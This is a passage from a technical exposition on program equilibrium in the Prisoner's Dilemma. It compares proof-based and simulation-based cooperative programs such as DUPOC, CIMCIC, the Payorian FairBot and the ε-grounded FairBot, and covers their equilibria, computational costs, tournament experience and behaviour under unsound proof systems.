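Critch and colleagues considered getting around this with a symmetry argument, but thought it wasn't quite valid. The argument is that DUPOC and CUPOD look like mirror images, so they should take opposite actions. Since DUPOC can't be the one that cooperates while the other defects, it would have to defect and CUPOD would have to cooperate. However, exchanging C and D in DUPOC's code gives CUPOD's code but doesn't exchange them inside the procedure that checks proofs, so a proof about cooperation might be short while the corresponding proof about defection is long.

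In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues made the argument work by choosing a proof system in which the exchange is exact. Their system S is Peano Arithmetic with one extra symbol for each action. They add an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. They include this axiom in two versions, so that exchanging the symbols turns each into the other.

Exchanging the two action symbols throughout any proof in S gives a proof of the exchanged sentence with the same number of symbols. The axioms of arithmetic don't contain the action symbols, so they stay the same, and the added axiom becomes its other version. The rules of logic work the same way for any symbol, so every step is still valid.

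To refer to programs in these sentences, Duclaux and colleagues give each program a name that contains the action symbols. For a pair such as DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k), both names contain the same code number and an instruction for filling in the two actions, and they differ only in the order of the action symbols. Exchanging the symbols therefore turns one program's name into the other's. If S referred to DUPOC(k) by an ordinary number, the exchange would leave that number unchanged, and the new sentence would still be about DUPOC(k) instead of CUPOD(k).

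The outcome then follows quickly:

1. DUPOC(k) searches for a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k).
2. CUPOD(k) searches for a proof that DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k).
3. Exchanging the actions turns either of these sentences into the other. So if one has a proof of at most k symbols, the other does too, and the searches either both succeed or both stall.
4. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, which soundness rules out.
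5. So both searches stall. DUPOC defects and gets 3, and CUPOD cooperates and gets 0.

This holds at every budget, and Duclaux and colleagues checked it in Lean. DUPOC is thus another hidden defector, although nobody designed it to exploit CUPOD. The argument needs only that the two sentences' shortest proofs, if they exist, have equal length, so it doesn't depend on how long a proof of a stalled search has to be.

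The theorem confirms the conjecture for S, a system built to be symmetric. Critch and colleagues allowed any system that meets their efficiency assumptions. If a system writes one action with more symbols than the other, swapping the two actions in a proof might lengthen it slightly. A proof of exactly k symbols could then fit within one program's budget while the swapped proof slightly exceeded the other's, and step 3 would fail.

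Step 3 also needs equal budgets. Suppose DUPOC's budget is large enough to list and check every string CUPOD considers. To defect, CUPOD would have to prove that DUPOC's search finds no proof. The known lower bound on proofs of Con(n), the statement that no contradiction has a proof of at most n symbols, implies that CUPOD's budget is too small for that proof. CUPOD therefore cooperates, DUPOC proves this by checking every string, and both get 2. If CUPOD's budget is larger by that much instead, DUPOC can't prove that CUPOD's search finds no proof, so DUPOC defects. CUPOD can prove this and defects too, and both get 1. So in this match, when one program has a vastly larger budget, both programs take the action it was trying to prove the other would take.

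### When cooperating after a stall pays

The two-stage program lets us consider the default separately from the search. It uses its default only when it fails to find a proof of either action. If its author changes the default to defection, the program behaves like DUPOC, because the second search no longer makes a difference.

Suppose that both searches will stall. Let a be the chance that the opponent cooperates if the program's default is to cooperate, and b the chance that it cooperates if the default is to defect. The expected payoffs are:

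- for cooperating by default, 2a + 0(1 − a) = 2a;
- for defecting by default, 3b + 1(1 − b) = 1 + 2b.

Cooperating is better only if 2a > 1 + 2b, which means a > b + 1/2. The margin depends on the payoffs. For example, if mutual defection had a payoff of 0 and cooperating with a defector had a payoff of −1, a would have to exceed b by only 1/3.

If the opponent's action doesn't depend on the default, a equals b, and defecting is better by exactly one point, as in the original game. A cooperative default can be better only if the opponent's action depends strongly on the default. For example, if the opponent runs the program to the end and copies its action, a is 1 and b is 0. If some opponents copy and the rest ignore the default, cooperating is better only if more than half are copiers. If the opponent instead predicts the default and matches its prediction, and is equally accurate for both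 defaults, cooperating is better only if its predictions are right more than three times in four.

These proportions apply only to opponents against which both searches stall. A program with a large budget can usually prove that a copier will cooperate, so copiers are rarely among these opponents. The rest include programs with tangled code, programs whose own choice depends on a stalled search, and programs written to hide their defection. The last group may defect because the default is cooperation, which could make a smaller than b. Cooperating by default makes more sense when the budget is tiny. With a budget of 10 symbols, a program can't prove anything about a copier, so it gets 2 from the copier if it cooperates by default and 1 if it defects by default.

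Two copies of a program also share a default, and if both searches find nothing, the copies do better if that default is to cooperate. This gives a player a reason to choose a cooperative default only if one person writes both programs or both authors are sure to reach the same decision. Otherwise, changing the default in one player's program doesn't change the program the other player submitted.

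Some situations offer more than two actions. As Critch and colleagues note, a program that reaches no conclusion still takes an action, even if only to do nothing or to delay further. Suppose a player can withdraw from the game and get s points whatever the opponent does. After a stall, the expected score is 2a for cooperating, 1 + 2b for defecting and s for withdrawing, and the best choice is the action with the highest score. Withdrawing is never better than defecting if s is 1 or less, because a defector always gets at least 1. If s is 1.5, withdrawing is best when a is below 3/4 and b is below 1/4. Against an opponent that ignores the default, the program should then withdraw if the chance that the opponent cooperates is below 1/4 and defect if it is above.

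Delaying the decision is equivalent to having a larger search budget, since only the final actions affect the payoffs. If searching longer lowers DUPOC's payoff by c points, it is worthwhile when the chance that it turns mutual defection into mutual cooperation is greater than c. This assumes that the opponent cooperates only if DUPOC does. If the opponent would cooperate anyway, finding a proof of this lowers DUPOC's payoff from 3 to 2. For two CUPODs, a longer search can turn mutual cooperation into mutual defection. The longer search must also end at some point, so the program still needs a default action unless it avoids the stall, for example by sometimes cooperating at random.

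A program whose search finds nothing could also try to prove something less ambitious. Critch and colleagues add a third action, encroachment, to the Prisoner's Dilemma. An encroacher gets 4 against a cooperator, who gets −2, and 2 against a defector, who gets −1. Two encroachers get 0 each. They imagine a program that cooperates if it can prove mutual cooperation, otherwise defects if it can prove mutual defection, and encroaches if it can prove neither. They leave open whether such a program can work with bounded searches. The search for mutual defection has to depend on the failure of the search for mutual cooperation, and it isn't clear how to apply the bounded Löb theorem to that.

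### Defaults in a population of programs

How often a default pays off depends on which opponents a program meets. Duclaux and colleagues studied this with a set of eight programs, all with the same large budget. Four of them are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD. The others decide by running the opponent against simple programs:

- TitForTatBot runs the opponent against CooperateBot and copies what the opponent does there.
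- DBot runs the opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite of what the opponent does there.
- OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a copying program, and defects if the opponent does neither.

The table sorts each program's eight opponents, a copy of itself included, by the outcome of the match.

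| Program | Both cooperate | Only the opponent cooperates | Only this program cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | itself, CooperateBot, TitForTatBot | CUPOD, DBot*, EBot* | none | DefectBot, OBot |
| CUPOD | CooperateBot, TitForTatBot, DBot, EBot | none | DUPOC | itself, DefectBot, OBot |
| CooperateBot | itself, TitForTatBot, OBot, DUPOC, CUPOD | none | DefectBot, DBot, EBot | none |
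| DefectBot | none | CooperateBot, DBot | none | itself, TitForTatBot, OBot, EBot, DUPOC, CUPOD |
| TitForTatBot | itself, CooperateBot, DUPOC, CUPOD | DBot, EBot | OBot | DefectBot |
| DBot | CUPOD | CooperateBot | DefectBot, TitForTatBot, OBot, EBot, DUPOC* | itself |
| OBot | CooperateBot | TitForTatBot, DBot, EBot | none | itself, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD |
| EBot | itself, CUPOD | CooperateBot, DBot | TitForTatBot, OBot, DUPOC* | DefectBot |

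The starred outcomes depend on hinges, which the table assumes are false. If the hinges are true, DUPOC and its opponent both cooperate in those matches.

In this study, a program scores 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Each of the eight programs plays one match against every program, including a copy of itself. CUPOD reaches mutual cooperation in four matches and DUPOC in only three, but DUPOC scores 15 points in total, more than any other program, while CUPOD scores 7.

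Duclaux and colleagues then computed all the equilibria of the game in which each player picks one of these programs or randomises among them. The equilibria fall into three groups:

| Group | Programs used | Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | DUPOC, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3), EBot (1/6) | 11/18 | 1.5 |
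| Full defection | DefectBot, alone or mixed with OBot | 0 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DUPOC with probability at least 1/9. No other program appears in all of these equilibria, and CUPOD appears in none of them.

We can calculate the 1/9 from the table. Suppose a player chooses CooperateBot with probability x, TitForTatBot with probability z, and DUPOC otherwise. The other player gets 2 by cooperating and must not be able to get more by switching programs.

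- DefectBot would get 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from the other two, so 3x can be at most 2. This limits x to 2/3.
- OBot would get 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and nothing from DUPOC, so 2x + 3z can be at most 2. If x is 2/3, this limits z to 2/9.

Together x and z can reach at most 8/9, which leaves at least 1/9 for DUPOC. This minimum depends on the payoffs, and the same calculation gives 1/4 if the payoff is 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. In both cases, DUPOC makes switching to DefectBot or OBot unprofitable, and CooperateBot and TitForTatBot can't do this without it.

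Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so Duclaux and colleagues also simulated which equilibrium a population would reach. They used replicator dynamics, a model in which programs meet at random and a program's share of the population grows when it earns more than average. They drew 1,000 starting populations at random, with every mix of the eight programs equally likely.

All 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and DUPOC's final share was at least 15% in every one. DUPOC, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot all survived in 955 populations, and only DUPOC survived in 8. Once only these three programs are left, they all earn the same, so nothing drives CooperateBot out.

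If the hinges are true, DUPOC gets 2 instead of 3 from DBot and EBot, and 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation. The other 41 were still at full defection when the simulation ended. DUPOC can spread even in those populations, because it does as well as DefectBot against defectors and gets 2 from other DUPOCs. But it spreads very slowly while it is rare, because it seldom meets another copy.

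The results also depend on which programs are in the set. With the hinges false, removing CUPOD does not change how many populations reach full cooperation. Adding CupodTrollBot and a similar program that defects only against DUPOC lowers the share to 97.5%. The second program cooperates with DefectBot, so it helps DefectBot and hurts DUPOC. When Duclaux and colleagues added two more proof-based programs to these ten, every population again reached full cooperation. One of the two added programs, which cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, survived alongside DUPOC in every population.

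None of these simulations penalizes programs for time spent searching or includes programs with small budgets. They therefore leave out the conditions in which a cooperative default would help most, and the penalty DUPOC would incur for finding its proofs.

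## Can a program be designed so that its search does not stall?

A larger budget makes a stall less likely, but DUPOC(k)'s search is already impractical for very short proofs. With 100 different symbols, there are about 10⁴⁰ strings of up to 20 symbols. A computer that checked a trillion per second would need about 3 × 10²⁰ years, more than 20 billion times the age of the universe. No useful proof fits into 20 symbols, and each additional symbol multiplies the number of strings by 100.

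Checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one. A checker that reads a million symbols per second can verify a million-symbol proof in about a second. Most of DUPOC's computation is therefore needed only because it has to search for a proof without guidance.

### Starting with the right proof

Critch and colleagues suggest changing the order of the search. If the list begins with the proof that DUPOC(k) cooperates with itself, both copies find it in a fraction of a second and cooperate. The bounded Löb theorem still applies, because it doesn't depend on the order in which a program tries the strings.

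The program has to keep the rest of the list, even though it never searches it when facing a copy of itself, because the stored proof relies on the program cooperating whenever there is a proof of cooperation within k symbols. If a programmer deleted everything except the check of the stored string, the code would no longer guarantee this, and the string would not be a valid proof about the shortened program.

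The proof also has to refer to the program that contains it. If each contained the full text of the other, each would have to be longer than the other. The programmer can avoid this by storing a short procedure that writes out the proof and fills in the program's own text by quining.

A stored proof helps only against the opponents it was written for. It doesn't apply to DefectBot, so DUPOC(k) goes through the entire list before it defects. A time limit would prevent this, but the program might then miss a proof of up to k symbols, and the argument for cooperation requires it to find every such proof. Heuristic searches, which try promising steps first, may also miss a short proof, so one would have to show that the heuristic finds the proofs that the argument uses.

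Critch and colleagues nevertheless expect practical versions to use heuristics, like those in HOL and Coq, two systems for writing and checking formal proofs. In 2022 they listed as an open problem whether two DUPOCs built this way can run on an ordinary retail computer and halt in mutual cooperation. They conjectured that the answer is yes, and also asked how much the two implementations could differ. The Lean project by Duclaux and colleagues doesn't answer this, because it proves that two DUPOCs cooperate but doesn't run either program's search.

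The opponent could also supply the proof. Players in the program game can't send messages, but each program reads the other's source code, so a player can put a proof in a comment. A DUPOC that checks such comments first is still unexploitable, because it rejects invalid proofs. The signed document that Critch and colleagues imagine for two institutions has a similar purpose, since each only has to read and verify it.

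When proofs are supplied, the player who wrote the program has to find the proof, and that player may know why the program cooperates even if its code is hard for others to analyze. A supplied proof can also be much longer than any the other program could find itself. At a million symbols per second, checking a proof of a billion symbols takes about 17 minutes. But someone still has to find the proof, and supplying it doesn't help if even the shortest one is longer than the checker's limit.

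### Proving a conditional instead

Another approach is to try to prove an easier statement. CIMCIC(k), "Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation", searches for a proof of at most k symbols that if it cooperates, its opponent does too. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. This conditional is weaker than the statement DUPOC tries to prove, because a few extra lines turn any proof that the opponent cooperates into a proof of the conditional.

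CIMCIC is unexploitable. It cooperates only if it has proved that its cooperation implies its opponent's. That implication is therefore true, so whenever CIMCIC cooperates, its opponent does too.

Two exact copies of CIMCIC(k) cooperate if k is large enough to allow a one-line proof, even though each program's cooperation is conditional on the other's. Each has to prove that if it cooperates, the other does too. Because the programs are identical, both halves of that conditional are the same sentence, "CIMCIC(k) cooperates with CIMCIC(k)". Every sentence implies itself, so the proof takes only one line.

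If the texts differ, the two halves of the conditional are different sentences and the argument needs the bounded Löb theorem, which applies as it does to two DUPOCs with different variable names. Critch and colleagues let p(k) be "both programs cooperate" and limit its proof to k/2 symbols. Adding a few lines to such a proof shows that either program's opponent cooperates. This also proves the conditional that each program searches for, because a conditional is true whenever its second half is true. A short proof of p(k) would therefore make both programs cooperate, so by the theorem they do cooperate when k is large.

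The same argument shows that CIMCIC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k), since the added lines also give DUPOC the proof it needs.

The conditional is especially useful against a program that copies CIMCIC's action. "If CIMCIC cooperates, the copier cooperates" follows directly from the copier's source code, so the proof doesn't require Löb's theorem. CIMCIC also cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, as DUPOC does. (Conditional tests can also mislead a program, as DIMCID's does.)

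### Payor's lemma

Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, proposed a different conditional, based on a lemma by James Payor:

- If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

The assumption looks similar to the one in Löb's theorem, which is □x → x. The proof is much shorter, though:

1. PA proves x → (□x → x), because if x is true, so is any implication that ends in x.
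2. So PA proves □x → □(□x → x). If x is provable, the implication in brackets is provable as well.
3. By assumption, PA proves □(□x → x) → x.
4. From lines 2 and 3, PA proves □x → x.
5. Since PA proves line 4, it also proves □(□x → x).
6. From lines 3 and 5, PA proves x.

As *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out, this proof uses only two facts about the box. If PA proves a statement, PA also proves that the statement is provable. And if an implication and its first half are both provable, so is its second half. The proof doesn't use □p → □□p or a sentence that refers to its own provability. Critch estimates that proving group cooperation takes about 6 lines this way, compared with about 18 if one proves Löb's theorem first.

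*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* interprets x as "the group cooperates" and □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning it will cooperate if its cooperation can be verified. The lemma then states that a group cooperates if verifying its trustworthiness is enough to make it cooperate.

Suppose three programs use proof systems that may differ but all extend PA. Let E be "all three cooperate", and let □ now mean "provable in all three systems". Each program cooperates if its own system proves □E → E. If all three systems prove this, all three programs cooperate, so □(□E → E) → E. The combined box has the two properties that Payor's lemma needs because each system's own box has them. By the lemma, E is provable, and all three cooperate.

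For two players, Payor (2023), in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, describes a simpler program. It cooperates if it proves the following:

- If it is provable that this program cooperates, then the opponent cooperates.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) calls this program the Payorian FairBot. Payor's idea was to break the regress where the opponent checks whether the program will cooperate, by assuming that this check succeeds. CIMCIC assumes only that it cooperates, but FairBot responds to a proof of cooperation, so CIMCIC would also have to show that it cooperates only if a proof of its cooperation exists. The Payorian FairBot doesn't have to show this, because its conditional against FairBot is FairBot's rule, which it can read from FairBot's source code.

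Two Payorian FairBots cooperate even if their source code differs. Let A be "the first cooperates" and B be "the second cooperates". The first searches for a proof of □A → B, and the second searches for a proof of □B → A.

1. Suppose A is provable. Then □B → A is provable too, because its second half is provable.
2. The second program is looking for that proof, so it cooperates. This shows that □A → B.
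3. PA can carry out steps 1 and 2, so □A → B is provable. The first program finds the proof and cooperates.
4. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the second program cooperates.

If the programs are exact copies, A and B are the same sentence, and the program's rule becomes the assumption of Payor's lemma. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares this approach with Löb's by how deep a chain of possible worlds each proof has to examine. Its proof for Payorian FairBots goes two worlds deep, while the author's earlier proof for ordinary FairBots went four.

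### Is the Payorian FairBot a new program?

When the searches are unlimited, the Payorian FairBot takes the same action as FairBot against every opponent. *Is there only one FairBot?* notes this equivalence, and one can prove it in two steps:

- If the opponent's cooperation is provable, then so is □A → B. The Payorian FairBot therefore cooperates whenever FairBot would.
- If the Payorian FairBot cooperates, it has found a proof of □A → B. That proof's existence is provable, so it is also provable that A is provable. Combining this with □A → B proves B, so FairBot would cooperate too.

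The equivalence means that the Payorian FairBot is unexploitable but has FairBot's limitations. For example, PA can't prove that the Payorian FairBot defects against DefectBot. *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot* is a July 2026 follow-up to *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*. After writing down his constructions, Payor had already conceded that their core mechanism resembles Löb's theorem more than he had thought.

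The two designs may still differ where the equivalence fails. The second step of the equivalence uses □p → □□p, which adds symbols when proofs have limited length. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) argues that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is sensitive to the strength of the participants' proof systems and that Payor's lemma looks easier to adapt to probabilistic reasoning.

### Trying longer and longer proofs

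A comment under *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* proposes a bounded version of the Payorian FairBot. The program tries i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to its budget k. For each i, it looks for a proof of at most i symbols of this statement:

- If "this program cooperates" has a proof of at most i + C symbols, then the opponent cooperates.

C is a constant. The program cooperates as soon as it finds such a proof, and defects if it finds none by the time i reaches k. The comment claims, but does not prove, that two such programs cooperate if both budgets are large enough and that both defect otherwise.

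Because the program tries short proofs first, its running time depends on the length of the shortest suitable proof. If it searched in dictionary order, it would have to check every string that starts with "a", including strings of k symbols, before reaching a short proof that starts with "b". Even when the program tries short proofs first, its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and it has to use its whole budget against an opponent that never cooperates.

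The constant C causes a more serious problem. Suppose the program finds a proof for some i, but the shortest proof that the program cooperates is longer than i + C symbols. The first half of the conditional is then false, so the conditional is true whatever the opponent does, and the program may be cooperating with a defector. The obvious proof that the program cooperates encodes the i-symbol proof and verifies it, which takes about E(i) symbols. Even if encoding only multiplies a proof's length by a constant factor, E(i) exceeds i + C once i is large enough.

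One could fix this by replacing i + C with a limit L(i) large enough to fit the encoded proof and the number k. Then, whenever the program cooperates, there is a proof of at most L(i) symbols that it does. This makes the first half of the conditional true, so the opponent cooperates too, and the program is unexploitable.

Two programs A and B with this change should still cooperate:

1. Suppose "A cooperates" has a proof of at most L(i) symbols.
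2. Adding a few lines gives a proof that A cooperates if B's cooperation has a short enough proof. This is the conditional that B is looking for.
3. If B's budget has room for this proof, B cooperates.
4. Steps 1 to 3 prove A's conditional. The argument is the same for every i, so its length grows only with the number of digits in i and in the budgets. For some moderately large i, it fits into i symbols, and A finds it and cooperates.
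5. Exchanging A and B shows that B cooperates.

This is only an outline. A full proof would have to specify L and count the symbols in each step. In reply to a question about bounded versions, Critch said he thought that x has a proof of medium length if there is a short proof that x is equivalent to "there is a long proof that a short proof of x would make x true", but he hadn't written out the calculations.

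The comment also suggests that the program assumes too much about what its opponent can prove, and that a weaker assumption might allow more cooperation.

None of these programs exploits CooperateBot. A discussion under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* covers adding a second search, as PrudentBot does, and what the program should do if that search stalls. One design cooperates only if it proves that the opponent would punish defection, so it defects if the search stalls. Another defects only if it proves that the opponent would cooperate even with a provable defector, so it still cooperates if the search stalls. One commenter prefers the second design because a program with little computing power would otherwise often defect by mistake against a more capable one and lose the benefits of cooperation.

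The second design also needs a limit on how long it searches for a way to exploit its opponent. One proposed rule sets this limit slightly above the length of the proof of mutual cooperation that the program has already found. The opponent can then determine how far the search will go, but it still has to prove that the search will fail. The same requirement makes the outcome uncertain for a bounded PrudentBot. When the rule was proposed, it had not been checked to see whether it works.

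### Simulation that stops at random

A program can run its opponent instead of searching for proofs. *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) introduced the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates immediately with probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result.

When two copies play, each simulation may start another, but every run has a chance ε of stopping the chain. The last run cooperates, the run above it copies that action, and so on up to the original program. Both players therefore always cooperate, and the random choice affects only how long this takes. The average chain has 1/ε runs, including the original, which is 20 runs if ε is 0.05. At that value, about 0.6% of chains have more than 100 runs.

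The total time also depends on how the programs run each other. With ε at 0.05, the average total time is 20 times that of a single run if every run takes equally long. If each layer of simulation instead slows the program by some factor, the time grows exponentially with depth. A slowdown of 5.3% per layer is then enough to make the expected time infinite, even though every chain eventually stops.

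Against DefectBot, the program gets 0 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 − ε. DefectBot gets 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chains longer:

| ε | Average number of runs against a copy | Payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

Two ε-grounded FairBots are a program equilibrium if ε is at most 1/2. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability c, which is the same in the simulation and the real match because the opponent receives the same input in both. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, and the opponent's average payoff is 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c. If ε is at most 1/2, this is highest when c is 1, which gives the opponent 2, so no program can do better than another ε-grounded FairBot. If ε is greater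 than 1/2, DefectBot gets more than 2. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* gives the limit as 2/3, but uses payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for defecting on a cooperator.

The note shows that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CIMCIC as well as with DUPOC. PrudentBot needs a small change, because the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot and so fails PrudentBot's original second test. The revised test requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If ε is 0.05, the ε-grounded FairBot passes this test for any θ up to 0.95, and both programs cooperate. With a higher θ, PrudentBot defects.

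These matches require proofs about a program that makes random choices. In the note, the program therefore takes a string of random bits as an additional input. If ε is 1/16, for example, the program cooperates immediately when the first four bits are all 0. The proofs then need to cover only that case and the case in which the program runs its opponent.

Running the opponent can take a lot of computation even when the program is simple. With probability 0.95, an ε-grounded FairBot that plays against DUPOC(k) must run DUPOC's entire search. Oesterheld argued in 2019 that simulation is more efficient than proof search. Critch and colleagues reply that verification can be faster if the program starts with proofs that avoid the regress. Whether each claim holds depends on the opponent. Two simulators playing each other need about 20 short runs each, while two DUPOCs with the right stored proof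 need only one check each.

### More than two players

The random stop doesn't work as well with three players. Suppose each program cooperates with probability 0.05 and otherwise runs both of the others. Each run then starts an average of 1.9 new ones, so the tenth layer of simulations has about 613 runs on average. The probability q that the whole process ends satisfies q = 0.05 + 0.95q², because a run that starts two simulations ends only if both of them do. This gives the process only about a 5.3% chance of ending.

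According to the note, none of the robust designs it considers is enough to reproduce Tennenholtz's general result for games with any number of players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer returned to the subject in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025), which studies the equilibria that programs can reach by running one another.

Characterising these equilibria first requires a definition of simulation-based programs. Such programs should depend only on what the opponent does, but copy-checking programs complicate this requirement. Two copy-checkers with slightly different texts behave differently, so a program that responds to its opponents' behavior could treat them differently even though their rules are essentially the same. In Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld explains that the 2025 paper defines simulation-based programs recursively,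 partly to address such problems.

### What happened in tournaments?

Source-code tournaments impose limits that the theory usually leaves out. The tournament in which Filan saw so many programs check for a certain string was held on Manifold, a prediction-market site. Contestants wrote JavaScript programs under a character limit, and any program that ran for too long was disqualified. Some contestants still wrote fairly sophisticated programs.

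Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament, around 2014, in which many programs searched the opponent's code for a particular word. He believes the winning program contained such words but defected anyway. He doesn't think these contests reflected the strategic situation very well, partly because most contestants were thinking about text checks.

The Manifold tournament also rewarded strategies that have no counterpart in the two-player program game. Contestants could submit up to three programs and bet on the winner. Filan realized afterwards that he should have submitted two programs that cooperated only with his third, and bet on the third. A program's high score in such a tournament therefore doesn't show that two players who both submitted it would be in equilibrium.

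Oesterheld wrote a version of the ε-grounded FairBot in a dialect of Lisp for a tournament test in 2018. Organisers of tournaments for modal agents instead avoid the problem of running time by calculating each outcome from the agents' formulas, so no agent has to search for a proof. Critch and colleagues describe this calculation as efficient enough for dozens of entrants, but contestants can submit only programs that such formulas describe.

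### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Cost | Cooperates with | How an opponent can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC, listing strings | Exponential in the length of the proof | Programs whose cooperation has a short proof, including itself | It can't |
| DUPOC, starting with a stored or supplied proof | One check if the proof applies; otherwise the full search | The same programs | It can't |
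| CIMCIC | Exponential in general, but the proof for an exact copy takes one line | Itself, DUPOC, CooperateBot and copying programs | It can't |
| Payorian FairBot with increasing proof lengths | Exponential in the length of the shortest suitable proof | Itself, if the outline above is correct | Possibly, if L(i) is too small |
| ε-grounded FairBot | About 1/ε runs against a copy; otherwise usually one run of the opponent | Programs that cooperate with it, even if nobody can prove that they do | By defecting, which gains 2ε over mutual defection |

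Changing the order of the search or the statement to be proved makes some proofs easier to find, but the proof-based designs can still stall when the opponent's cooperation depends on a fact that has no short proof. The ε-grounded FairBot can cooperate in such cases because it observes what the opponent does, but it has to wait for the opponent's calculation to finish and loses a little to defectors.

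## What happens when a program accepts a false proof?

DUPOC, CIMCIC and PrudentBot are unexploitable only if every proof they accept has a true conclusion. Critch and colleagues leave one function, the proof checker, unwritten in their paper, and assume it is sound when they prove that DUPOC can't be exploited and that CUPOD never exploits anyone. The assumption fails if the axioms are false or the checker has a bug.

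### A contradiction within the budget

Suppose the proof system proves a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, in L symbols. Any sentence follows from a contradiction in a few more lines, so once k is slightly larger than L, DUPOC(k) finds a proof that DefectBot cooperates with it. DUPOC(k) then cooperates and gets 0, and DefectBot gets 3. CUPOD(k) finds a proof that CooperateBot defects, so it defects and gets 3 from an opponent that always cooperates.

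For large k, the table compares a sound system with one that can prove a contradiction within the budget. The first action and payoff belong to the program named first.

| Match | Sound system | Contradiction within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC, DefectBot | D, D (1, 1) | C, D (0, 3) |
| CUPOD, CooperateBot | C, C (2, 2) | D, C (3, 0) |
| DUPOC, CUPOD | D, C (3, 0) | C, D (0, 3) |
| PrudentBot, CooperateBot | D, C (3, 0) | C, C (2, 2) |
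| DUPOC, DUPOC | C, C (2, 2) | C, C (2, 2) |
| CUPOD, CUPOD | D, D (1, 1) | D, D (1, 1) |

Every search now succeeds, unless the opponent's source code is so long that the program can't write down the sentence about that opponent within its budget. Apart from that case, no program uses its default action, so DUPOC acts like CooperateBot and CUPOD acts like DefectBot. When the two play each other, DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects, which is the one outcome that both programs' guarantees were supposed to exclude.

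The last two rows don't change, because copies of these programs also find their proofs when the system is sound. Someone who tested DUPOC only against copies of itself would see nothing wrong.

### Which false axioms do no harm?

A proof system can have a false axiom and still be consistent. If it is consistent, DUPOC is safe against every opponent that always halts. Suppose such an opponent defects. Its computation is finite, so any system that includes basic arithmetic can prove that it defects by tracing the steps. If the system also proved that the opponent cooperates, it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore never proves a false statement about what a halting program does.

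The same reasoning protects CIMCIC, which looks for a proof that its cooperation implies its opponent's cooperation. If CIMCIC cooperated while the opponent defected, the system could verify both actions and so refute the implication.

This is compatible with the case of the FairBot that adds the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA and loses to an opponent that cooperates only on finding a PA proof of 0 = 1, because that opponent searches without a limit. It never finds a proof and never stops looking, so no finite computation shows that it defects, and FairBot's system can prove the false statement that the opponent cooperates and still be consistent.

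Barasz and colleagues can include such opponents because their agents are formulas of arithmetic. An agent defects if its formula is false of the ordinary numbers, even if no computation would ever show that it is false. Tennenholtz's program game excludes such opponents because every program in it must reach an answer.

If we limit the opponent's search to n symbols, the opponent halts and defects. The system can then list all strings of up to n symbols and prove that none is a PA proof of 0 = 1. It still proves that such a proof exists, but for each particular n it also proves that any such proof is longer than n symbols. The false axiom therefore never affects what the system proves about a search that ends.

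### Long-running opponents can reach deeper flaws

If a system is inconsistent but its shortest proof of a contradiction is much longer than k, DUPOC(k) will never find the contradiction but may still be exploitable. The following bound is derived from the definitions and is not a published result.

1. Suppose an opponent halts and defects, but DUPOC(k) cooperates with it. Then there is a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent cooperates.
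2. Let T be the length of the shortest proof that the opponent defects. Such a proof exists because the opponent halts.
3. Together, the two proofs give a contradiction of about k + T symbols.
4. The shortest contradiction has L symbols, so T must be at least about L − k.

An opponent can therefore exploit DUPOC(k) only by defecting in a way that takes nearly L − k symbols to prove. Suppose L is a billion and k is a million. DefectBot's defection has a proof far shorter than 999 million symbols, so it can't exploit DUPOC(k), but a program that runs a long calculation before defecting might be able to. If verifying each step of the calculation took 1,000 symbols (an invented figure), about a million steps would be enough, which an ordinary computer can run in a fraction of a second.

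A long calculation isn't sufficient, because the system must also have a short false proof that the opponent cooperates. Suppose someone adds the axiom that a certain calculation of ten million steps ends in an even number, when it ends in an odd one. The opponent runs this calculation and cooperates only if the result is even. The axiom gives DUPOC(k) a short proof that the opponent cooperates, so DUPOC(k) cooperates, but the opponent gets an odd number and defects. Proving the contradiction requires working out the true result, which may take billions of symbols if there is no shortcut. DUPOC(k) therefore gets 0 even though any proof of a contradiction is far longer than its budget allows.

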